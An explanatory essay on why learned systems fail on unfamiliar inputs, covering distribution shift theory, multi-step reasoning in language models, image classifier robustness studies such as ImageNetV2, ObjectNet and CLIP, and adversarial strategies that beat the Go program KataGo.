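# Why learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what multi-step reasoning has to do with it

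## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what multi-step reasoning requires

Machine learning is a way of building software in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To separate cats from dogs, a developer collects labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the outputs mostly match the labels. Image classifiers, Go programs, the perception software of driverless cars and the language models behind chatbots are all built in roughly this way. Such systems often do very well on inputs like their training examples but can do far worse on inputs that differ. The problem tends to grow when the answer takes several steps of reasoning, each of which depends on the one before. Scaling systems up has not solved it. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) still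 starts from the observation that systems outdo people on hard tasks and fail on much simpler ones.

### Low error on one distribution, high error on another

Suppose the training data consist of n pairs, each an input x with its correct output y. Write f(x) for the model's output, and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how bad that output is given y. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

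(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Behind the n examples stands the *training distribution*, P: the probability with which different inputs, and the outputs that go with them, occur in the data a system learns from. What a developer would really like to know is the expected error under P, which weights the loss on every possible pair by how often that pair turns up:

R(f; P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

(Where inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) Nobody can compute this exactly without the whole distribution, which nobody has. Developers estimate it by keeping some examples out of training and averaging the loss on those. The estimate is good if there are plenty of these examples and they come from the same P. A reported test accuracy of 99% is usually an estimate of this kind.

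In use, inputs arrive with other probabilities, Q. The expected error becomes:

R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The losses are the same in both formulas and only the weights differ. For example, a hypothetical classifier that errs on 1% of daytime photographs and 60% of night ones has an expected error of about 1.6% if night photographs make up 1% of the data. If day and night photographs are equally common, the same classifier's expected error is 30.5%. A difference of this sort between the training inputs and those a system receives in use is called a *distribution shift*. An input is *out of distribution* (OOD) if it is very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution.

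A short proof shows that no learning method can by itself guarantee correct answers on inputs excluded from training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, supposes that a set A of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in use. Two possible worlds could have the same correct answers outside A and opposite answers inside it. Both would produce identical training data, so any method would learn the same model in both, and that model would be wrong on A in at least one of them. A model can also fail on inputs that look familiar. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, gives the extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight.

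So a claim that a system will cope with new inputs always leans on some assumption about how P and Q are related. A theorem by Ben-David and collaborators, which Zhao sets out, shows what has to be assumed when the task is to sort inputs into two classes:

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here d measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers from the chosen family can change from one set of inputs to the other, and λ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on both. Training reduces the first term, but the other two can stay large regardless, and λ cannot be calculated without correct answers for inputs from Q.

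Zhao gives three reasons why a model with tiny training error may fail on new inputs. The inputs may lie in a region the training data never covered, the correct answers may follow a different rule, or the model may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicted the answer only in the training data. The textbook chapter gives an example of a shortcut. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and used students as the comparison group because healthy older men were hard to recruit. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption without being useful in a clinic.

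### Five kinds of novelty

"Unfamiliar" covers several situations that are worth keeping apart, because a system can cope with one and fail at another.

*New appearance* means that the task stays the same but the input looks different. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. *New elements* are basic pieces absent from the training data. An example is software that follows typed commands such as "walk" and "jump" and is then given "hop", a verb that was not in any of its training examples.

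A *new combination* arranges familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the example of someone who knows "jump" and understands "twice", and so can follow "jump twice" the first time they hear it. *Compositional generalization* is the ability to solve a new combination of operations that were each learned separately or in other combinations.

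An input can be unfamiliar because of its *greater length*, as when the commands in training had at most three parts and the new one has ten. Solving longer instances of a task than any seen in training is called *length generalization*. An input can also come with *new rules*, which change what counts as correct. For example, a program that learned ordinary Sudoku might have to solve a grid whose diagonals also must not repeat a digit.

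Gangloff and Hůla built an experiment that separates some of these. Their puzzles are six-by-six grids in which every row and column must contain each of six symbols once, with two to four extra rules drawn from a pool of 49. They trained a small network, of about a million parameters, on 500 sets of rules. The network received either a coded description of the extra rules or two solved grids from which to infer them. On new combinations of rules it had trained on, it completed 99% of puzzles correctly with the description and 95% with the solved grids. They also tested it on rules it had never trained on, whose components (such as the type of rule and the direction it runs in) had never occurred together. On these, the network given the description was less accurate than one given no information about the rules, though solved grids still helped. One small network on one family of puzzles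 is weak evidence for a general law, but the experiment does show near-perfect recombination and failure on new rules in the same system. It also shows that the categories overlap, since a "new" rule can itself be a new combination of old parts.

Models sometimes succeed on unfamiliar inputs. In the puzzle *Countdown*, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports on small language models trained only on puzzles with three or four numbers. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers, and models reached around 40% with six. These figures are generous because they count a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. Still, a model that had only memorized answers to three- and four-number puzzles would be unlikely to score this high.

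### Language models and chains of steps

Most of the later cases concern language models. A *language model* is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and that generates text by predicting one token after another. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, such as those with a correct final answer.

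A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. Researchers found in 2022 that prompting models to write one improved their answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought by default. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first to become widely known.

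One requirement of reasoning is abstraction, which means recognizing the structure of a problem even when its surface details change. "Ada is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cleo" has the same structure as "the red train left before the blue one, and the blue one before the green". A system that recognizes this structure can work out which item comes first in both cases, and in new cases about other subjects. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes abstract reasoning as recognizing patterns and relationships in intangible concepts, and lists inferring a rule from a few examples among the tasks that even advanced models did poorly on.

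Multi-step reasoning also requires a chain of dependent steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reasoning in which each step builds on the previous one. If Ben's height relative to Cleo's is wrong, everything that rests on it is in doubt. This dependence is particularly difficult for language models because nearly all of them are transformers, a neural network design that sends each token through a fixed number of layers. A model can therefore do only so many sequential operations before it must output something. The paper cites a theoretical result that a transformer of fixed depth cannot, in a single pass, solve problems whose number of necessary steps grows with the input, such as determining whether a path links two points in a network. Writing out a chain of thought eases this limit because the model can use earlier tokens as scratch paper when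 producing each new one.

Models can also skip intermediate steps. Pan and colleagues review work on questions that require linking two facts. Researchers found that models sometimes answered these questions from a direct association between the starting name and the final answer, without representing the fact in between. When the researchers removed those associations, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Answering from such associations is one form of *pattern matching*, which means producing an answer based on its resemblance to training examples, without a procedure that covers all cases.

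Even a system that has the right procedure can fail on long problems, because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and every step must be right, then a chain of T steps succeeds with probability p to the power T. With p = 0.99, that gives 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100. An unfamiliar input that lowers p from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces the success rate by less than one percentage point on a single step, but from 90% to 37% over 100 steps. This seems to be a good part of why systems do so badly when a problem combines unfamiliar inputs with long chains of reasoning.

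Real systems violate the formula's assumptions in several ways. One is that their errors can be correlated. A model could execute every step correctly on 99% of problems and get every step wrong on the remaining 1%. Its average accuracy per step would be 99%, yet it would solve 99% of hundred-step problems.

A system can also catch its errors. If a check detects nine errors in ten and the system redoes those steps once, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 rises to about 0.999, and success over 100 steps rises to about 90%. The check may happen in the model's own chain of thought, where the model can write that the last line looks wrong and try again. It may also come from the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation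 Models*, claim that such checking helps most on harder, less familiar inputs. But a retry helps little if the system makes the same mistake each time.

The length of a written chain is a poor estimate of T. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the final answer, so an error in one of those steps would do little harm.

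### When the training data are most of the web

Gangloff and Hůla could list exactly what their network had trained on for the small grid puzzles. Nobody outside the company can do this for a large commercial language model, and probably nobody inside can say precisely which inputs are out of distribution. Wang and colleagues give several reasons. Developers often keep the training text secret or document only part of it. Training also runs in stages, each with its own data, so an input can be ordinary for one stage and unfamiliar for another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of the web text from the first stage but none of the later examples of instructions and responses. If the model fails on that request, the problem is in following instructions rather than missing knowledge. Users may also ask for anything, so there is no limit to the possible shifts.

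Almost any twenty-word sentence is new as an exact string of words, so a researcher who calls an input unlikely has to choose the respect in which it is unlikely, such as its topic, format, length, or the structure of its solution. The same input can be unlikely in one respect and common in another.

For large models, researchers can often only estimate statistically how much a test overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, compares its source images with the training data of open models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of those models. For closed models, it builds on that estimate. Test problems, or close copies of them, can also appear in the training data. This is called *contamination*, and it lets a model score well on a test it could not otherwise pass.

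Researchers have three ways round this, and each has a price.

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on data they have made themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because real-world data entangle many factors and test problems leak into them. It also derives a bound on error that grows with the distance between training and test distributions. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, objects that toy experiments on strings of letters may reveal little about reasoning models, which work in human language and can switch approaches midway. His objection is fair against the strongest conclusions people draw from toy models, but it has less force against the narrower finding that a particular network, trained on known data, did not learn a particular rule.

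One way to create an unfamiliar input is to alter a familiar problem by changing a name, a number or the order of the sentences. If a system solves the original but fails a variant that needs the same procedure, it probably solved the original partly because the problem was familiar. It is difficult to make a variant that is no harder than the original. Larger numbers mean more carrying, and an extra sentence can make a question ambiguous for people as well.

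The remaining way is to invent a new task and keep it secret until the test. The task stops being new once it or similar tasks enter the training data, and even a secret task may have familiar parts. Gangloff and Hůla argue that ARC, a set of visual puzzles each with its own hidden rule, has familiar parts because the puzzles follow human visual conventions. A high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with those conventions.

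### Three explanations of a failure

When a system fails on an unfamiliar, multi-step problem, it may never have learned the procedure, and may have solved familiar problems only because they resembled its training examples. It may have learned the procedure but execute it unreliably, so that errors accumulate over the steps. Or the test may be faulty because the answer key is wrong, the problem is unsolvable, or a limit on output length cuts the answer off.

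All three have defenders in the argument over reasoning models. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm". His working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval" from the training data, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, emphasizes execution and wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called some prominent negative results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He works for a company that sells such models, and he gave no new experiment in the essay. But if he is right, a real failure can be limited to one generation of models, so it matters a great deal when a result was obtained and which systems were tested.

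The explanations predict different patterns of failure, so evidence can often separate them. If execution is unreliable, accuracy should decline fairly smoothly with length, staying close to p to the power T, errors should be scattered over the steps, and repeated attempts or outside checking should help a good deal. If a procedure is missing, accuracy should drop even on short problems once they stop resembling the training data, the same wrong answer should keep coming back, and extra attempts should help little. If the test is at fault, failures should cluster on particular items or at a particular limit, careful people should make mistakes there too, and repairing the test should eliminate the failures.

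In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a sound procedure or executes one poorly. A model may have a sound procedure for short cases and none for long ones, and correlated errors can make poor execution look like ignorance. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough to distinguish the two, so one usually has to read the wrong answers.

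## Image classifiers tested on new photographs

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs the name of the object in it. The network does this in a single pass, so small errors cannot accumulate over a chain of steps. If accuracy falls on new photographs, the cause must be either what the network learned from its training photographs or how the test was built.

For most of the 2010s, the standard test for image classifiers was ImageNet, a set of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". Researchers trained networks on 1.28 million of the photographs and measured their accuracy on another 50,000. By 2018, the best networks gave the right class as their first answer for about 83% of the test photographs.

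### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the original test images, and kept to pictures uploaded in roughly the same years. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. For each class, the researchers drew ten candidates whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images. The resulting 10,000 photographs, called ImageNetV2, should have been about as hard to classify as the originals.

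Every network was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top scorer fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

An obvious suspect was overuse of the old test. Researchers had tuned their designs against the same 50,000 images for years, and might have ended up fitting those images in particular. In that case later networks should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. In fact they gained slightly more. With accuracies in percent, the networks lay close to this line:

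accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder than the originals, and showed that a small change in how they selected the photographs could reverse this. When they instead chose the ten candidates with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test and 14 points higher than on the matched set. Both new sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had checked the labels in both by hand.

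Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the loss to how the pictures were matched. Each selection frequency came from about ten workers, so it was noisy. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter, unlike the Flickr candidates. A selection frequency of 75% was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet picture. The paper compares this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look two-headed until they are tossed again.

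Engstrom and colleagues remeasured selection frequency with 40 workers per image and got averages of 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. So the drop seems to be mostly due to ImageNetV2 being harder than its makers intended. Still, the networks' accuracy fell with a rise in difficulty that careful researchers had failed to notice.

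### ObjectNet and the background shortcut

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 workers to photograph household objects at home, using software that randomly assigned a room, a camera angle and one of 50 rotations. Pictures posted online, by contrast, tend to show objects in their usual places and from their usual side. The final set had 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven people averaged around 95% when asked which objects were in the scene. Unusual positions and rooms were enough to lower the networks' scores, without anyone searching for pictures that would fool them. Researchers later did run that kind of search against Go programs.

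Image classifiers fail on new photographs partly because they learn shortcuts. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a cow shows grass. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects a brown shape on a green field will do well on test photographs from the same source but fail on a cow on a beach. Training doesn't discourage this, because relying on the grass lowers the loss as well as relying on the cow does. Real networks do pick up such cues. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites experiments on popular datasets in which networks could still predict an object's class after researchers had removed the object from the picture.

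It is harder to say how much of the ObjectNet loss comes from backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between the best and worst camera angles, and 20 between the best and worst rotations. These gaps are probably too large, because they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging. With about 40 pictures per class and room, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more.

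*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises another objection, which is that Barbu and colleagues showed cluttered scenes with several objects to networks built to name only one. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency*, a reanalysis found that much of the drop went away when the networks saw the object in isolation. Either side can cite this result, because if a network recognizes a teapot once the kitchen around it is removed, the kitchen may have misled it, or it may have been unclear which object to name.

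Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures. With 8 pictures per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On eleven other datasets, 8 pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. A few examples evidently do not cover all the ways a chair can be positioned in a room. Still, retraining only the last layer leaves the network's visual features unchanged, so these results are weak evidence of what full retraining could do.

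### Accuracy on the line

Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, though the gap between their accuracy on the two tests stayed about as wide. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in many other datasets, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Plotting each model's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on the shifted one gives points that fall nearly on a line, regardless of the model's design, training set size or training length. The correlation is weaker for some shifts, such as certain artificial distortions of small images and one set of tissue slides.

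Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy on the whole set is:

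accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to accuracy turns it into a linear function of s. This holds for both the old test and the new one, each with its own μ and σ, so the two transformed accuracies are also linear functions of each other. In this model, a better network has more of one general skill, and its transformed accuracies on the two tests rise in a fixed ratio.

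*Effective robustness* is the accuracy a model has above the line. For ResNet-152, the line for ImageNetV2 predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, which is well inside the sampling error of about 0.9. The same calculation gives 1.5 points for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 0.4 for the top scorer of 2018. Six years of better designs had moved networks a long way up the line and hardly at all off it. (Fisher vectors, a method that predates these networks, come out at 5.3 points, but their ImageNet accuracy is only 35%, and Recht and colleagues found that the transformed accuracies fit a line better than the raw percentages do.)

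### Special training methods and wider data

Some researchers responded by designing training methods for unfamiliar kinds of image. These methods typically use training data from several *domains*, meaning sources or styles such as photographs, sketches and clip art, to find features that work in all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test for these methods, DomainBed, and published the results in 2021. As *CLIPood* (2023) describes the procedure, the network is tested on one domain at a time and trained on the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, when all the methods were tuned with equal care, the special algorithms hardly beat ordinary training on the pooled data. This is not very surprising, because a feature that works for photographs, paintings and clip art can still fail on sketches, and there is no way to tell from the training data which features will fail.

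The first large rise above the line came from CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained it to match images with captions, using 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. In training it receives a batch of images with their captions, scores every image against every caption, and learns to give the true pairs high scores and the mismatched pairs low ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the class whose caption scores highest. Researchers call this *zero-shot* use because CLIP needs none of ImageNet's labelled examples.

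Zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet and, according to OpenAI in *CLIP*, closed up to 75% of the gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on other images. Slides by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, report gains in effective robustness of 6 to 74 points on five shifted tests. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) extended the trend and predicted that a zero-shot model with about 91% accuracy on ImageNet would lose no accuracy under these shifts.

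CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied them separately. One of their training sets, ImageNet-Captions, pairs ImageNet photographs with text, so a network can learn from it in CLIP's way without seeing a wider range of images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds no effective robustness in networks trained on this set and reports that they typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests, so captions and the matching objective alone do not explain CLIP's robustness. When Fang and colleagues switched to a different collection of captioned photographs, robustness changed substantially. They ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the training objective,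 and concluded that robustness depends mainly on the choice of training images.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six public sources of captioned images and found that the benefit of training on each varied considerably from one shifted test to another. Later adaptation to a single dataset can undo part of this benefit. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests, and *Interpreting CLIP* likewise finds that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces effective robustness without eliminating it.

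### Handling novelty, or meeting less of it

CLIP may have succeeded because training on varied images taught it features that carry over to kinds of images absent from its training data. Another possible explanation is that its training images, collected from across the web, already included sketches, paintings and blurred snapshots, so the tests were no longer unfamiliar.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an early attempt to decide between these explanations, removed training images that closely resembled the test images. CLIP still did well, which favoured the explanation that it had learned better features. But removing near-copies of particular sketches left all the other sketches in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that at least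 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures had remained.

They therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as photographs, *renditions* (sketches, paintings, graphics) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on most of these labelled images to sort nearly 200 million more, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size and tested them on photographs and renditions.

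| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when trained without them, but it was slightly more accurate on photographs than when trained on the random sample. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not close the gap. This is strong evidence that CLIP's apparent ability to recognize images in new styles came largely from having trained on those styles. The comparison is better controlled than the one between CLIP and ResNet because the model's design and the amount of data stay fixed.

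Some ability did carry over. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with many classes, although the classifiers may have missed a few renditions. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. The models apparently learned features from photographs that were useful for drawings, but learned them much more efficiently from a fairly small number of drawings.

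*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that training CLIP on more varied domains improved its accuracy on unseen ones, though it still failed on some. Training on some classes in a given style did not always help with other classes in that style. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats may still do badly on sketches of dogs. This is a failure of compositional generalization, even though the task involves hardly any steps.

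The best evidence for the other reading comes from images that are unusual even for the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that older tests with added blur or noise are no longer out of distribution, since web collections contain many blurred and noisy pictures. They created six new distortions, including rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with image patches like stickers, and breaking it into bent vertical lines. By one automatic measure of distance between image collections, the new test is about 70 from the web collection LAION, while the older one is about 40.

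The task was to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes. A large network pretrained with CLIP's method correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures, 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. Fine-tuning on pictures with the same distortions raised the last two figures to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained a lot of useful information that the network's original features had missed.

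People also found the pictures hard. Li and colleagues tested 19 people, showing them each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best of the 58 vision models far outscored the best person on stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark. People and models were about level on the mosaics and the two distortions that break up the picture with lines, and people beat every model on the most heavily broken vertical lines. People had been well ahead on similar tests a few years earlier. Models and people also made mistakes on different pictures, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely on many cues at once, probably including background pixels. If so, a shortcut such as using the background can even help with an unfamiliar image when the distortion has spoiled the object but left some of the scene.

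This is difficult to compare with the result on renditions, because Li and colleagues' best models were far larger, had trained on far more images and had only 16 classes to choose from. Wide data probably does both, but the controlled experiment suggests that most of the gain on new styles comes from making those styles familiar.

Newer systems that combine vision with language still have this problem. *OODBench* (February 2026) reports that all the models it tested scored significantly lower on its harder out-of-distribution images than on ordinary ones. It uses a scoring model to decide which images are out-of-distribution, so the set may lean towards pictures that are already difficult for such systems. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how often users will encounter the problem.

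## Superhuman Go programs beaten by an unusual strategy

An image classifier answers in a single pass, whereas a Go program can examine thousands of possible continuations before each move. This search gives the program many chances to correct its initial evaluation, so one might expect it to handle unfamiliar positions better.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last of them. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which became the strongest Go program available to the public.

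### How KataGo chooses and learns its moves

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The *policy* gives a probability to each possible next move, and the *value* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo combines them with look-ahead by a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score. In its standard form the score is:

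Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the value estimates so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached the position, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well, along with moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. In each pass, called a *visit*, the search follows moves to a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates Q for every move along the way.

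KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its policy to match the results of the search and its value estimate to predict who won. The network thus learns part of what the search found, which makes the next search better. With 64 search visits per move, KataGo plays above human level, and with 4,096 it is much stronger than the best human players. But it trains almost entirely on positions that tend to arise when two copies of the same program play each other.

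### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used much the same method to train an attacker. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Because the attacker started from random parameters, it first faced an early, weak version of KataGo, then later versions, and finally versions with more search.

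The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones inside KataGo's territory, where they cancelled KataGo's points under the computer rules, and KataGo passed without removing them. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo when it played without search. People would normally agree that such stones are lost, so the result is arguably a quirk of scoring. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

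The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, the attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so either could easily be off by ten points. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

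The attacker loses to human amateurs but wins by exploiting one weakness. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied its games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, Shin Jinseo, whom Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) calls the world's strongest professional, received two extra stones and a time advantage when he played KataGo in 2026.

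### The ring that looks safe

The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a large ring, while the attacker builds its own stones around the outside. The ring is now in danger because it has the attacker's stones on both sides and a limited number of liberties. KataGo could still save it, but plays elsewhere because its network evaluates the ring as safe. The attacker closes in and captures the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

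Self-play hardly ever produced such positions. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated in a 2023 comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a case notable enough to make the Go news comes up every few years. Both players in self-play also misjudge a ring in the same way, so neither has much reason to threaten one, and the mistake seldom leads to a loss.

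Wu also suggested an explanation for the failure. KataGo's network was *convolutional*, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could relay a running total from stone to stone. If the total is three when it reaches a stone from the east, and that stone has one liberty of its own, the total relayed west is four. This works if the group has ends. Around a ring, the totals can keep circulating and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might register as having ten. A correct method has to track which points have already been counted, which takes up more of the network's capacity and is almost never useful in ordinary games.

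Wu was over 70% confident in the broad explanation. His best evidence is that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25 but differed sharply in a few places at layer 26, and later training on ring positions changed the same places. This is good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, and it shows roughly where in the network the error arises, but the double counting is still a conjecture.

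A network can also compute the right answer and fail to use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) read out a move from each layer of the chess network Leela and found puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. Steering the network away from its learned preference for safe moves recovered most of these solutions. If this happened in KataGo, the correct status of the ring would be present somewhere in the network, whereas Wu's account implies that the network never computes it. The difference at layer 26 is compatible with both explanations.

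### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a form of *adversarial training*, or training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. By May 2023, the original attacker lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

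*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from the same programme and added two defences. The first alternated training between KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which any two points on the board can exchange information within one layer. This program, trained from scratch by self-play, reached roughly top human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

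The real test of each defence was an attacker trained specifically against the finished program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
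| Nine rounds | Long ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, gives the ring attack on the December 2023 network a win rate of only 27% at 65,536 visits. But finding an attack usually took much less computing power than training the defender. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much.

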